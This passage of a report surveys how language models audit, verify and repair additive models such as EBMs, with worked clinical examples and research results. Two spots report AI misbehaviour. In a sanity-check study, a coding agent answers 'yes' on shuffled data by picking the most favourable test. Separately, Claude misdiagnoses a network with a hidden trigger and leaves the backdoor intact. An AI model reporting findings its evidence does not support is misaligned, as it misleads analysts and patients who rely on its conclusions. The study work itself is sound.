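| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| All six | 41.9% | 68.0% |

A table of road traffic shows how the graphs can help. The planted effect depended on month and temperature together. With Python alone, GPT-5.6 Luna chose weather description and month, a pair with 336 possible combinations for only 1,000 rows, so chance patterns were likely. With the additional material, it compared six of the EBM's pair terms and chose correctly. But the material also contained correlations and other statistics, so the graphs may not account for the whole gain. On faults in the data, accuracy stayed at 84%.

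Planting effects in the data is more realistic than adding them to a finished model, because the EBM has to learn them, as it learned the asthma effect. But the questions revealed more than the stroke prompt did. In a typical question, the language model was told that some input had a peak in its effect and had to identify the input and the peak's location. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often a language model reports a peak when there is none. One planted effect imitates the asthma effect by giving a single category unusual outcomes, but the language model only has to find the category that stands out, without knowing that the direction is medically implausible.

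Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) did measure false alarms in *CriticAL*. They paired simulated datasets with statistical models, some correct and some unable to reproduce a feature of the data, such as its extreme values. GPT-4 Turbo proposed 24 statistics for each pair, and a program kept only those on which the data differed significantly from the statistical model's simulations. This procedure criticized correct models at a rate close to the chosen significance level. In a separate example without the filter, the language model's criticism led to revisions that often added irrelevant inputs. Such a filter can control false alarms about poor fit, but it would have missed the pneumonia model's asthma effect, which fitted the data well.

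People also miss planted flaws. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists an income model with six built-in issues. Six participants used an EBM's graphs, and five used SHAP, a method for explaining less readable models. They noticed 2.5 issues on average. One of the six issues was a false spike in income at age 38, which the researchers had created by giving that age to 10% of the high earners. Only four participants questioned it, although the researchers had asked directly about age and income. A language model that returns a long list with the flaw at the top could improve on this result if someone checks the list.

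None of these studies gave a language model the component graphs of both flawed and clean EBMs and counted its detections and false alarms. The stroke study's published models and flaw key would make such a test fairly easy to run. Researchers could add the six EBM flaws to the graphs and pair terms, give a language model the flawed and clean versions as text, and apply the same judging rules. Smaller versions of each flaw, with shifts of 0.2 or 0.5, would show how large an error must be for the language model to detect it.

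## Checking each claim before anyone relies on it

The graphs of an additive model are its whole calculation, so an auditor can check any sentence about the model against them and get a definite answer. Nobody has to trust the language model's description. This is the main reply to the objection that a language model that misreads graphs and raises false alarms seems a poor guide to a model people can read directly.

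When the source is itself an approximation, a sentence can match it exactly and still give a wrong idea of how the model behaves. SHAP, for example, explains a less readable model by splitting each prediction into one contribution per input. A language model can put these numbers into words, but Lengerich and colleagues point out that its explanation will then be approximate too. They add that instability in the explanation method, or deliberate attacks on it, could produce strange results.

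*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* notes that an auditor with query access can test claims about any model's behaviour, additive or not, by running predictions, without data on what happened to patients. Checks on additive models give more general answers. If an EBM has no pair terms, subtracting two values on a feature's graph gives the effect of that change for every patient. In a neural network, the same change can raise the risk for one patient and lower it for another, so queries give only an average or the results for the patients tried.

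Being able to check claims protects readers only if someone runs the checks and the claims are precise enough to test. After finding that one flag on albumin could mean three different things, Lengerich and colleagues called for ways to verify a language model's statements, but they did not build one. Such checks are needed, since 60% of the checkable problem reports in the stroke audits failed the preset check. Checking sentences can't reveal what the language model left out, but a program can list every effect above a chosen size and mark those that no sentence mentions.

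### One claim about creatinine

One of the surprises GPT-4 listed for the pneumonia model was that predicted risk falls as creatinine rises above about 5.0 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues published the graph of this effect as an image without its values, so the numbers below are invented, though they fit the overall death rate in the pneumonia records.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Contribution (log-odds) | 95% interval | Patients | Deaths |
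|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.0 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 12,000 | 1,270 |
| 2.0 to 5.0 | +0.62 | +0.37 to +0.87 | 410 | 75 |
| 5.0 to 10.4 | +0.38 | −0.05 to +0.81 | 160 | 24 |
| Above 10.4 | +0.15 | −0.86 to +1.16 | 35 | 4 |

The auditor first has to restate the claim as an input, an interval, a direction and a size. "Risk falls above creatinine 5" could mean that patients just above 5 have a lower predicted risk than patients just below it, which is true in this example. It could also mean that patients above 5 have a low predicted risk, which is false, because their odds of dying are about 1.5 times those of patients with creatinine up to 2.0. A doctor who understood the claim the second way might send very sick people home.

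A testable version would be "The contribution of creatinine falls by 0.24 from the 2.0–5.0 interval to the 5.0–10.4 interval." The auditor can ask for this form from the start. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra had to give the input, the cut point and the change in log-odds for every step it reported. All 102 of its replies followed the required format, and the researchers did not have to discard any entries.

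The program subtracts one contribution from the other and gets 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24. The claim is correct, and the odds of dying are about 21% lower above the cut point, other things being equal. If GPT-4 had written that the odds halved, the program would have confirmed the direction but rejected the size. The imprecision of "about 5.0" causes little trouble because an EBM's curve can change only at the edges of its intervals, so the program can look for the nearest edge.

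The stroke study's check required a change of at least 0.25, so it would have rejected this claim. That rule treated whether an effect exists and whether it is large enough to matter as one question. It is better to record the exact size and let the auditor decide separately which effects are too small to pursue.

The rough calculation used for the Titanic graph gives the step an uncertainty of √(0.25² + 0.43²) ≈ 0.50 and a 95% interval from −0.74 to +0.26, so the data would be compatible with a rise. Lengerich and colleagues fitted their model on 100 resamples of the data, so an auditor with the fitted curves could also measure the step in each curve. If the risk fell at 5.0 in 83 of the 100 curves, the evidence for a real fall would be weak.

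Fang and colleagues offer a possible alternative to resampling. In their version of the EBM, each point on a curve is approximately a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The difference between two points is then also a weighted sum, so one could probably derive an interval for the step itself. But this would require fitting a different model from the one under audit. Their theory also covers numerical outcomes with constant noise, not yes-or-no outcomes, and it assumes that the true curve has no sudden jumps, which treatment thresholds can cause.

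The number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. GPT-4's output also included a second fall in risk after 10.4, which is a drop of 0.23 in the table. Only four of the 35 patients in the top group died. If one more had died, the group's log-odds would have been about 0.26 higher, enough to cancel the drop.

**Testing the claim on new data.** The uncertainty intervals are valid only if the step was chosen in advance, but the language model chose it because it looked odd. If a model contained 300 steps that were pure noise, about 15 of them would have 95% intervals that excluded zero, and a search for surprises could easily pick those. New data avoid this problem because the claim is fixed before the test. The auditor could run the stroke study's test, a logistic regression with one extra term for the claimed relationship, on later patients.

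A claim can fail this test just because there are too few patients. With a new dataset the size of the one in the table, a real fall of 0.24 would pass only about one time in six. The auditor would need about nine times as many patients for an 80% chance of passing. The stroke study also repeated the test with each large country left out in turn, and every relationship that held kept its sign. The pneumonia records come from 78 hospitals, so an auditor could leave out one hospital at a time to see whether the creatinine effect comes from one hospital's treatment practices.

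The claim in this example is therefore true of the model but uncertain for patients, and the auditor's report should give both results. These checks do not cover GPT-4's suggestion that patients with very high creatinine received more aggressive care. The auditor would need treatment records to test that.

### Extracting claims from prose

Language models often write free text instead of structured claims. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that extracts the claims from such text, checks them and has the text corrected. The texts used a table of SHAP values to explain individual predictions by random forests, which combine many decision trees. The system could therefore check only whether a text agreed with the SHAP table, which might itself misrepresent the forest.

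He and Martens used 100 predictions from five datasets on subjects such as exam results, credit and stroke. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a short text about the four most important inputs for each prediction. A second language model then extracted each input's rank in importance, the sign of its effect and the person's value for it, and a simple program compared these with the table. One text about a student had errors in all three. It gave the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4, described the effect of weekend drinking as positive instead of negative, and swapped the ranks of two inputs.

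The system then told the writer which inputs had which kind of error, without giving the right answers, although the writer could look them up in the table. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the checking and the rewriting, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Most of the original errors were in the ranking:

| | Original texts | After two revisions |
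|---|---|---|
| Correct ranks | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Correct signs | 95.8% | 100% |
| Correct values | 99.0% | 99.8% |

He and Martens generated four batches of texts and deliberately started with the worst, so the share of unfaithful texts could be lower in ordinary use.

Some of the errors would be especially harmful in an audit for surprising effects, which depends on reporting counterintuitive results correctly. For one student, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing. The generated text described it as a disadvantage, which agrees with common sense but contradicts the table. GPT-4 had followed the graph in the earlier tests with swapped and inverted graphs, but this case shows that an auditor can't count on that.

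Revising the texts for style made more of them unfaithful. He and Martens added another language model to suggest ways to make the texts flow better, and after two revisions 25 to 28 of the 100 texts were unfaithful. The added model sometimes recommended grouping similar effects together, which changed their order, or reversing an effect to make the text more plausible. An auditor should therefore repeat the check after every edit, even one that seems purely stylistic.

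The checker also reported errors in texts that were arguably faithful, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" did not make clear which of two inputs mattered more. He and Martens tried to solve this by having five language models extract the claims and vote. This reduced Claude's remaining unfaithful texts from three to one, but the vote still produced a wrong extraction in 18 cases across the Claude-based systems. In four of these, all five models were wrong.

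He and Martens did not look for the opposite mistake, in which the checker passes an unfaithful text, because they considered a manual search too laborious. They relied instead on an earlier validation that had found no such cases with another language model. The final count of three is therefore the checker's own, and the true number could be higher or lower.

The scoring rule also favours vague writing. If a text mentions "many absences" without a number, the checker has no value to compare and counts the value as correct, so a writer could improve its score by removing numbers. An auditor of component graphs should instead reject any claim that does not give both an interval and a size.

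Longer texts are harder to check. When He and Martens doubled the number of inputs to eight, the share of correct ranks after two revisions fell from 96.8% to 82.9% for GPT-5 in one version of the system. A summary of the pneumonia model, which has 46 inputs, would probably be even harder to check.

The same method would work better for an EBM, since a text that agreed with the EBM's contributions would agree with the model itself. But rank and sign are not enough to describe a whole curve, such as the one in the creatinine example, where the contribution is negative at low levels and positive at high ones. A simpler approach would be to have the language model produce the structured claim first and a program write the sentence from it, so that no second language model would have to extract the claim from the sentence.

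### Turning a criticism into a hypothesis test

A language model can also write its claim as code. In an early example, the 2024 system CriticAL by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo received a description of a dataset and the formula of a statistical model, and wrote short Python functions to compare the model with the data. Each function T calculates one number from a dataset, such as how much more radon levels vary in basements than on first floors.

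The program then simulates m datasets from the fitted statistical model, applies the function to all of them, and calculates

p = (number of simulated datasets in which T is at least as large as in the real data) / m

A small p means that the statistical model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. Because GPT-4 Turbo proposed 24 functions at once, some would give a small p by chance. Li and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p by the number of tests. A single function needs an uncorrected p of about 0.002 or less to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

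The CriticAL paper reports error rates on six combinations of simulated data and statistical model, with 20 fresh datasets for each. In one of the faulty combinations, a normal distribution was fitted to data with many extreme values. With a threshold of 5%, CriticAL criticized about 5% of the correct models. The paper plots the true positive rate over all thresholds, and at every false positive rate CriticAL detected more of the faulty models than a test that looked only at the mean and variance. That test is a weak competitor, however, since a fitted normal distribution reproduces the mean and variance of almost any data. CriticAL did better partly because GPT-4 Turbo proposed suitable measures, such as kurtosis, which is sensitive to extreme values.

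In an example about radon in houses, the researchers left out an input for the floor where each measurement was taken. Five of CriticAL's 20 criticisms were significant, and four of these identified the missing input.

An auditor could apply the same test to an EBM by simulating each patient's outcome from the predicted probability. Suppose the model predicted 24 deaths among 160 new patients with creatinine between 5.0 and 10.4, and 38 died. Only about two in 1,000 simulated datasets would have at least 38 deaths, so the model's predictions for this group would be too low. The test would usually find no discrepancy on the training data, because the EBM fitted its curve to those same deaths.

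### Shuffled data and leading statements

A claim can pass a check even if the language model would have made a similar claim about pure noise. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They start from the principle of stability, which says that a conclusion is trustworthy only if it survives reasonable changes to the data, the question and the analysis.

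They gave GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent, 11 datasets from the BLADE benchmark. Each came with a yes-or-no question, and the agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers varied the task in five ways that should not mislead a competent analyst:

- They added irrelevant columns.
- They replaced the column names with codes.
- They shuffled the names among the columns.
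- They began the question with a strong statement that the answer was yes.
- They began it with a strong statement that the answer was no.

They ran each variation 20 times, for 100 answers per dataset. They then repeated all 100 runs after shuffling the values within each column separately. Shuffling destroys any relationship between the columns, so an agent that still answers yes is responding to something other than the data.

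The researchers applied two tests to the answers. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the answers on real and shuffled data:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here each f is the distribution of answers x on the scale from 0 to 100. The result is 0 if the two distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2. These are five of the 11 results:

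| Question | Mean answer, real data | Mean answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
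| Does children's use of social information vary by culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both tests, one passed only the Yes check, and five passed neither. The agent's average answer to the questions about those last five was no, so failing both tests does not mean it was wrong. But relying on one run is dangerous, because at least one run on the real data gave a yes for each of the 11 datasets.

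The boundary between passing and failing is somewhat arbitrary. The average answers on real and shuffled data were further apart for the school question than for the mortgage question, but the school answers varied more, so they overlapped more. With a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.2, both would have passed. Eight of the 11 datasets reached a stable classification within five to ten runs on the real data. The mortgage question took about 100 runs, and for the school question, samples of fewer than about 50 runs matched the final classification less than half the time.

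When the agent answered yes on shuffled data, it had usually misinterpreted statistical significance or relied on the most favourable of several tests. On shuffled data about extramarital affairs, it obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which provide no evidence of a relationship, but still answered 80. A program that compared the p-values with the conclusion would have caught this.

A language model did poorly when asked to estimate how stable a result was. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and estimate how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual results on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, whatever the true figure. An auditor therefore has to repeat the analysis to find out whether its conclusion is stable.

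### The same tests for component graphs

Rewolinski and colleagues tested agents that analyse data, not descriptions of component graphs, so the following adaptation is an inference from their method. The one important change is that the name of the input should affect whether a curve is judged surprising, but not how its shape is described.

| Change | How to apply it to an additive model | What a reliable language model should do |
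|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data | Shuffle the outcomes, refit the model and encode the new graphs | Describe the steps but treat them as noise |
| Irrelevant inputs | Add a column of random numbers before fitting | Give the same account of the other graphs |
| Anonymous names | Label the inputs "input 1", "input 2" and so on | Report the same shapes, but drop flags that need medical knowledge |
| Swapped names | Exchange the labels of two inputs, such as asthma and cancer | Report the same numbers under the new labels and reconsider which effects are surprising |
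| Leading statements | Add that experts have approved the model, or that it contains a serious error | Report the same effects and flags |

Shuffling only the outcomes makes a better null case than shuffling every column. The inputs then keep their realistic values and correlations, so the language model can't detect the null case from impossible combinations of inputs. Any pattern in the refitted graphs is due to chance.

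Suppose a language model flags a fall in risk at high creatinine in 18 of 20 runs on the real graphs. If it flags a similar fall in only one of 20 runs on models refitted to shuffled outcomes, the flag depends on what the real data contain. If it does so in 15 of 20, the flag is nearly worthless as a warning. Checking the claim against the graph would not expose this problem, because the fall does appear in the refitted model's graph, even though it is noise.

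Leading statements deserve particular attention because GPT-4's prompt for the pneumonia model implied that every graph has something surprising. An auditor could run the prompt with and without this implication and compare the number of flags on the shuffled models.

A full set of 200 runs for every graph would take a lot of compute, but an auditor should only need to repeat the tests when the language model or the prompt changes, because they measure how a particular model responds to a particular prompt. Looking up a claim takes so little compute that a program can do it for every sentence. These checks also catch errors that stability tests miss. If a language model left out the intercept in every run, its answers would be perfectly stable but wrong, and a program that recalculated the probability would find the mistake immediately.

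## Deciding what to do about a flagged effect

After a program confirms that a surprising effect exists in the additive model, the auditor has to find its cause, because a repair that suits one cause can do harm if applied to another. The graph is rarely enough to identify the cause, so the auditor needs other evidence. For example, a fall in predicted risk can look the same whether it comes from good treatment, a data error or chance.

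| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Treatment lowers the risk of the sickest patients | Treatment records show more or earlier care where predicted risk falls |
| The records store missing values as numbers | Many patients have exactly the same value, often 0 or the average |
| Few cases | Only a handful of patients or deaths lie behind the interval |
| Overfitting | The effect changes between refits or disappears in new patients |
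| Correlated inputs share an effect | The graph changes markedly when the auditor removes a related input and refits |
| A real finding | The effect holds in new patients and at other hospitals, and none of the other causes explains it |

New data can rule out chance as the explanation for a flagged effect, but not a treatment effect. Jumps in the graph at round numbers are a useful clue, because they almost always come from human behaviour or policy, according to *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022).

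GPT-4's two explanations for the fall in risk at high creatinine would lead to different repairs. A shortage of patients would justify smoothing the curve, while more aggressive care might be a reason to raise it. Nothing in the prompt could settle which was right, so both were only hypotheses. When Lengerich and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 without giving it a model, it gave plausible explanations even for surprises it had invented, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that the effect exists. It is more useful for suggesting which records to check.

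### Correcting the data

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar errors that need different repairs. The first is in the pneumonia records, where a heart rate of 0 means the rate was normal or unmeasured. The EBM subtracts 0.04 from the log-odds of these patients but adds 0.22 for any rate between 38 and 125, a range in which it had no data. A patient with a recorded pulse of 70 would therefore seem to be at higher risk than one with no recorded pulse. The researchers repaired the graph without retraining by lowering the curve in that range to roughly its level at 0. If hospitals will always record normal rates as 0, the repair is unnecessary because no patient will fall in that range.

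The second error concerns the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. In a set of intensive-care records, 60% of patients had no measurement, mostly because they seemed well. Their missing values were filled in with the other patients' average, 323.6, and the EBM's risk curve drops sharply at that value. Healthy patients without a measurement appear at the same point on the curve as sick patients whose true ratio is about 323, so no edit to the curve there can be right for both groups. The analyst has to give missing measurements their own code and refit the model.

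Two more advanced methods, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements, made the problem worse. They gave healthy patients ratios that were too low, which lowered the predicted risk of sick patients over a much wider range.

A script can find many of these errors without a language model. Chen and colleagues' version measures how sharply each interval differs from its neighbours, marks the most unusual 5% or so, and checks whether any of them contains the input's average. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous inputs in the intensive-care data, including one whose spike the researchers had missed by eye.

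### Forcing a curve to rise or fall

If experts know that risk should only rise with an input, the auditor can impose that shape. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* demonstrates a command that does this for a fitted EBM. The usual method, isotonic regression, finds the curve closest to the original that never falls, giving more weight to intervals with more people. Suppose three neighbouring intervals have contributions of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20 and contain 100, 100 and 300 people. The contribution falls from the second interval to the third, so the method replaces both values with their weighted average, 0.25.

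Analysts can also impose the constraint during fitting, but InterpretML's *Monotone models* almost always recommends editing the curve afterwards. In the developers' experience, constraining one curve tends to push the forbidden pattern into the curves of correlated inputs. If the data contain two copies of an input and the analyst constrains only one, the other can cancel the constraint's effect, so the constrained graph looks right but the predictions do not follow it. *Monotone models* makes an exception for relationships that are certain to run in one direction, as in some physical systems. Even after editing, a pair term that includes the input can break the one-way pattern.

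The main drawback of a constraint is that it removes real bends along with false ones. Body temperature, for example, is dangerous at both extremes, so a curve that can only rise would hide the risk of a very low temperature. An editor that changes only part of a curve avoids this problem.

### GAM Changer

GAM Changer is such an editor and runs in a web browser. The user selects part of a graph and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise or fall, flatten it to the value at one of its edges, or set it to zero (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability, Then What?*).

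After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy for everyone in a sample, for the people in the edited range, or for a group such as women. It also shows which other inputs distinguish the affected people from the rest. Users can undo any edit and record their reasons in a history. They must confirm every change before saving the model.

The research team, which included physicians, used the program on the pneumonia model. They raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 people in the sample, who were disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, but it is a poor test of such a repair because changing the predictions for so few people would hardly affect it, whether the edit was right or wrong. The team also removed the asthma effect, which gave asthmatic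 patients an average risk. They call this edit conservative, since one could argue that the risk should be above average.

Researchers who edited a model of sepsis in children based their edits on which errors they considered worse. They removed small dips in predicted risk at high temperatures, because a child whose temperature fell in a dip might miss treatment. They kept a suspicious rise in risk at very high blood pressures, even though those readings were probably recording errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, they say they might favour lower predictions.

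Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment. The participants rated it 6.1 out of 7 on average for ease of use, and all seven gave it full marks for enjoyment, but they were recruited through InterpretML's online forum and so were probably sympathetic to the idea. The participants disagreed about when to edit. The model predicted that people with very little debt were less likely to repay, and five participants thought this made sense, perhaps because such people had little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one because they wanted it to run in a single direction and the other because they did not want to punish people for having no debt.

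The study did not measure whether edited models led to better decisions. The researchers warn that their safeguards might not stop someone from adding a harmful bias or manipulating the predictions.

### An earthquake model edited to fit physics

Hsiao and colleagues edited their EBM of the Christchurch earthquake much more extensively and measured the result. They changed the graphs for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river. For the first two, they selected the points on each curve that agreed with physical knowledge and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to them. For distance, they drew a step by hand, because a riverbank gives only nearby ground room to slide. They added the edited curves together to make replacements for three pair graphs, and used a replacement where it differed from the original by more than 40% of the original's range.

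| On the test sites | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed slides, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. Hsiao and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because the model's effects now agree with physics. One site, which was 90 metres from a river and shook strongly but did not slide, shows why that is debatable. The original EBM assigned −3.7 to this combination of distance and shaking and correctly predicted no slide. The edited EBM assigned +3.2 and wrongly predicted one. If soil type kept the ground in place, as the researchers again suspect, the original was right for the wrong reason, and collecting soil data would be a better fix than editing the graph.

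The editing method may also have caused some of the loss. The replacement pair graphs repeat the shapes of the single curves, so the edited model partly counts the same effects twice. The best reason to trust physics over patterns in local data would be that the edited model does better in another earthquake, but the comparison could not show this because all the test sites came from the same one.

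### Dropping an input

If a troublesome input is removed and the model is refitted, the effect can move to a correlated input. For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Because of intensive care, only 6% of the asthmatic patients die, compared with 12% of the others. Inhalers make no difference to survival, but 800 of the asthmatic patients and 200 of the others use one. If a model with both inputs learns this exactly, asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.76, and the inhaler graph is flat.

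If the analyst drops asthma, the model can only compare people with and without inhalers. Among the 1,000 inhaler users, 48 asthmatic patients and 24 others died, or 7.2%. Among the 9,000 remaining patients, 1,068 died, or 11.9%. The refitted inhaler graph therefore shows a difference of

log(0.072/0.928) − log(0.119/0.881) ≈ −0.55

which is almost three quarters of the original asthma effect. The alternative is to keep asthma in the model during fitting and set its graph to zero afterwards.

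| Patients | Original model | Asthma dropped, model refitted | Asthma graph set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and inhaler (800) | 6.0% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| Asthma only (200) | 6.0% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Inhaler only (200) | 12.0% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| Neither (8,800) | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

Dropping asthma from the model's inputs leaves most asthmatic patients with a misleadingly low predicted risk and gives the same low risk to 200 people who never had asthma. Caruana therefore recommends keeping inputs that may cause problems during training, then deleting or editing their terms afterwards.

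This works well here because the whole effect is on one graph. An EBM can also split an effect between correlated inputs. One did so when a user in InterpretML's discussion gave it two identical copies of an input. If an EBM split the asthma effect between asthma and inhaler use, deleting the asthma graph would leave part of the effect on the inhaler graph, so the auditor also has to inspect the graphs of correlated inputs.

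### Predicting a different outcome

Setting the asthma graph to zero removes a misleading reduction in predicted risk, but it does not show how asthmatic patients would fare without intensive care. The model has to predict a different outcome to estimate that. Caruana and colleagues mention labelling every asthmatic patient as a death to reflect the care they received, but point out that this confuses receiving care with dying.

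A sounder method is to train the model only on people who did not receive the treatment. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, justify it with the equation

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Here Y is the recorded outcome, Y(0) is the outcome a person would have without the treatment, X is the person's recorded characteristics, and T = 0 means the person was untreated. The equation requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat was unrelated to how they would have fared untreated, and that some people of every relevant kind went untreated. The pneumonia records cover only hospital patients, so they cannot meet the second condition for predicting risk at home.

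Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for this problem without help. They asked 11 models for code to predict healthcare costs, job seekers' earnings, and repeat reports to a child-welfare hotline. In each case, past interventions had affected the recorded outcomes. Claude Opus 4.8 graded whether the code used an accepted method for predicting what the outcome would be without the intervention. In the main check on newer models, these grades matched a researcher's for 104 of 105 responses. The table shows how often the code used such a method.

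| Prompt | Language models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Explains in plain words how the intervention affects outcomes | Earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Explains in plain words how the intervention affects outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |

In 57% of the child-welfare responses that the newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, gave without a hint, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Most of these responses did warn that the predictions were not for people without the intervention. The healthcare result matters less than it appears to, because only 0.9% of the patients had received the intervention, so including them would probably change the predictions little.

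Even when the prompt told the newer models to train on untreated people, only 21% of the correct responses named an assumption behind the method. An auditor should therefore explain in the prompt how past treatment affected the records, and check the code as well as the explanation. But an auditor who has just found a surprising effect may not yet know that treatment caused it. A graph that shows asthma as protective might serve as a hint, but the study did not test this because the language models saw a description of the data and ten example rows, without component graphs.

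### Leaving the model alone

Sometimes the model is suitable as it is, but only for certain uses. Caruana considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers, although it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. AAAS reports that whether such a model is correct depends on its intended use. Restricting the model's use doesn't reduce its accuracy, but the restriction won't protect patients if a hospital later uses the insurer's model to decide admissions.

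### Repairs suggested by language models

The title of the 2023 paper by Lengerich and colleagues states that language models suggest repairs, and the abstract refers to repairs that "would remove the anomalies". But in the printed answers, GPT-4 listed possible causes and recommended further investigation and advice from clinical experts. It did not propose a new value for any part of a curve. The researchers did not carry out a repair or measure its effect.

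In Nusrat and Nusrat's later study of small neural networks for radiotherapy, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the flaw in 16 networks. Its edits removed the flaw from all 16 and changed a median of three numbers per network. Fourteen of the edits made no correct decisions wrong among about 420,000 test requests, and the other two made 2 and 18 wrong.

Edits based on a wrong diagnosis did much more damage. Claude diagnosed a fault in a network that had none, and changing two numbers to fix it made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. In a network with a hidden trigger, Claude blamed the wrong rule, and its edit left the trigger in place and caused 1,181 requests to miss a necessary review by a physicist. Claude gave both diagnoses only after it ran out of time or space and was pressed for an answer.

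Some repairs that had worked also failed when the researchers ran the networks with less precise arithmetic, a common way to save computing time. Claude had used such large numbers that the calculation overflowed, and in most of these cases the network then sent every request to automated planning without review.

Conventional retraining on 200,000 correctly labelled requests took about three seconds and repaired all 18 flawed networks, including the two Claude had not repaired. But it changed nearly every number in each network, so a physicist could not review the changes one by one. Claude's small edits are easier to review, and edits to an EBM's graphs would be even easier.

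It is hard to judge whether an edit to a clinical EBM is right, because a hospital usually has no exact written standard to test it against, and a model that treats asthma as protective would score better on existing patient records. A program can at least list every patient whose prediction would change and by how much, so a doctor can review the edit before the hospital adopts it.

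## Whether people find more errors with a conversational assistant

A doctor or bank manager who has to approve an additive model may prefer asking questions about it to reading an audit. Researchers have built conversational assistants for this purpose and tested whether people like using them, understand the model better, and find its errors. An assistant can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. For example, a user may get a quick, correct answer to every question and still miss a flaw they didn't ask about.

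### Quick answers to clear questions

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. TalkToModel uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a short program. If someone asks how important body mass index is for patients over 30, the program selects those patients and ranks the inputs for them. The system then runs the program and inserts the results into prewritten sentences. The language model never writes the answer, so it cannot invent a number, but it can mistranslate the question. In tests on three datasets, the best version wrote exactly the right program for 64% to 77% of questions, but for only 24% to 51% of those that needed a combination of operations missing from its training examples.

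The researchers tested TalkToModel with 45 health workers and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel and five similar ones using a point-and-click dashboard.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
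| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds. Among the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. Only 54% of the professionals agreed, although they had made no mistakes with TalkToModel on the questions they answered. One preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without help.

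These are large gains, but the questions only required people to look something up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several steps to answer with it, both about the most important inputs for a single prediction. TalkToModel made information easier to find, but the researchers did not ask anyone whether the diabetes model used glucose sensibly. The study therefore measured satisfaction and a simple kind of understanding, but not the ability to find errors.

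*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces TalkToModel's translator and prewritten sentences with one language model that chooses among 11 functions and writes the reply itself. In a study with 30 participants, people completed more tasks correctly and in fewer turns than with TalkToModel. But the new design is somewhat less reliable, since in separate tests 6% to 9% of its replies did not faithfully report what the function had returned. An auditor using such a system would need to check its replies against the model being explained, just as with a written narrative.

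### A bike-rental model weakened on purpose

One experiment combines an EBM with a language-model assistant and measures whether people find the EBM's errors. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather, time of day and calendar. They deliberately used only a small part of the data, which raised the average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced some implausible graphs, including one in which strong wind increased predicted demand.

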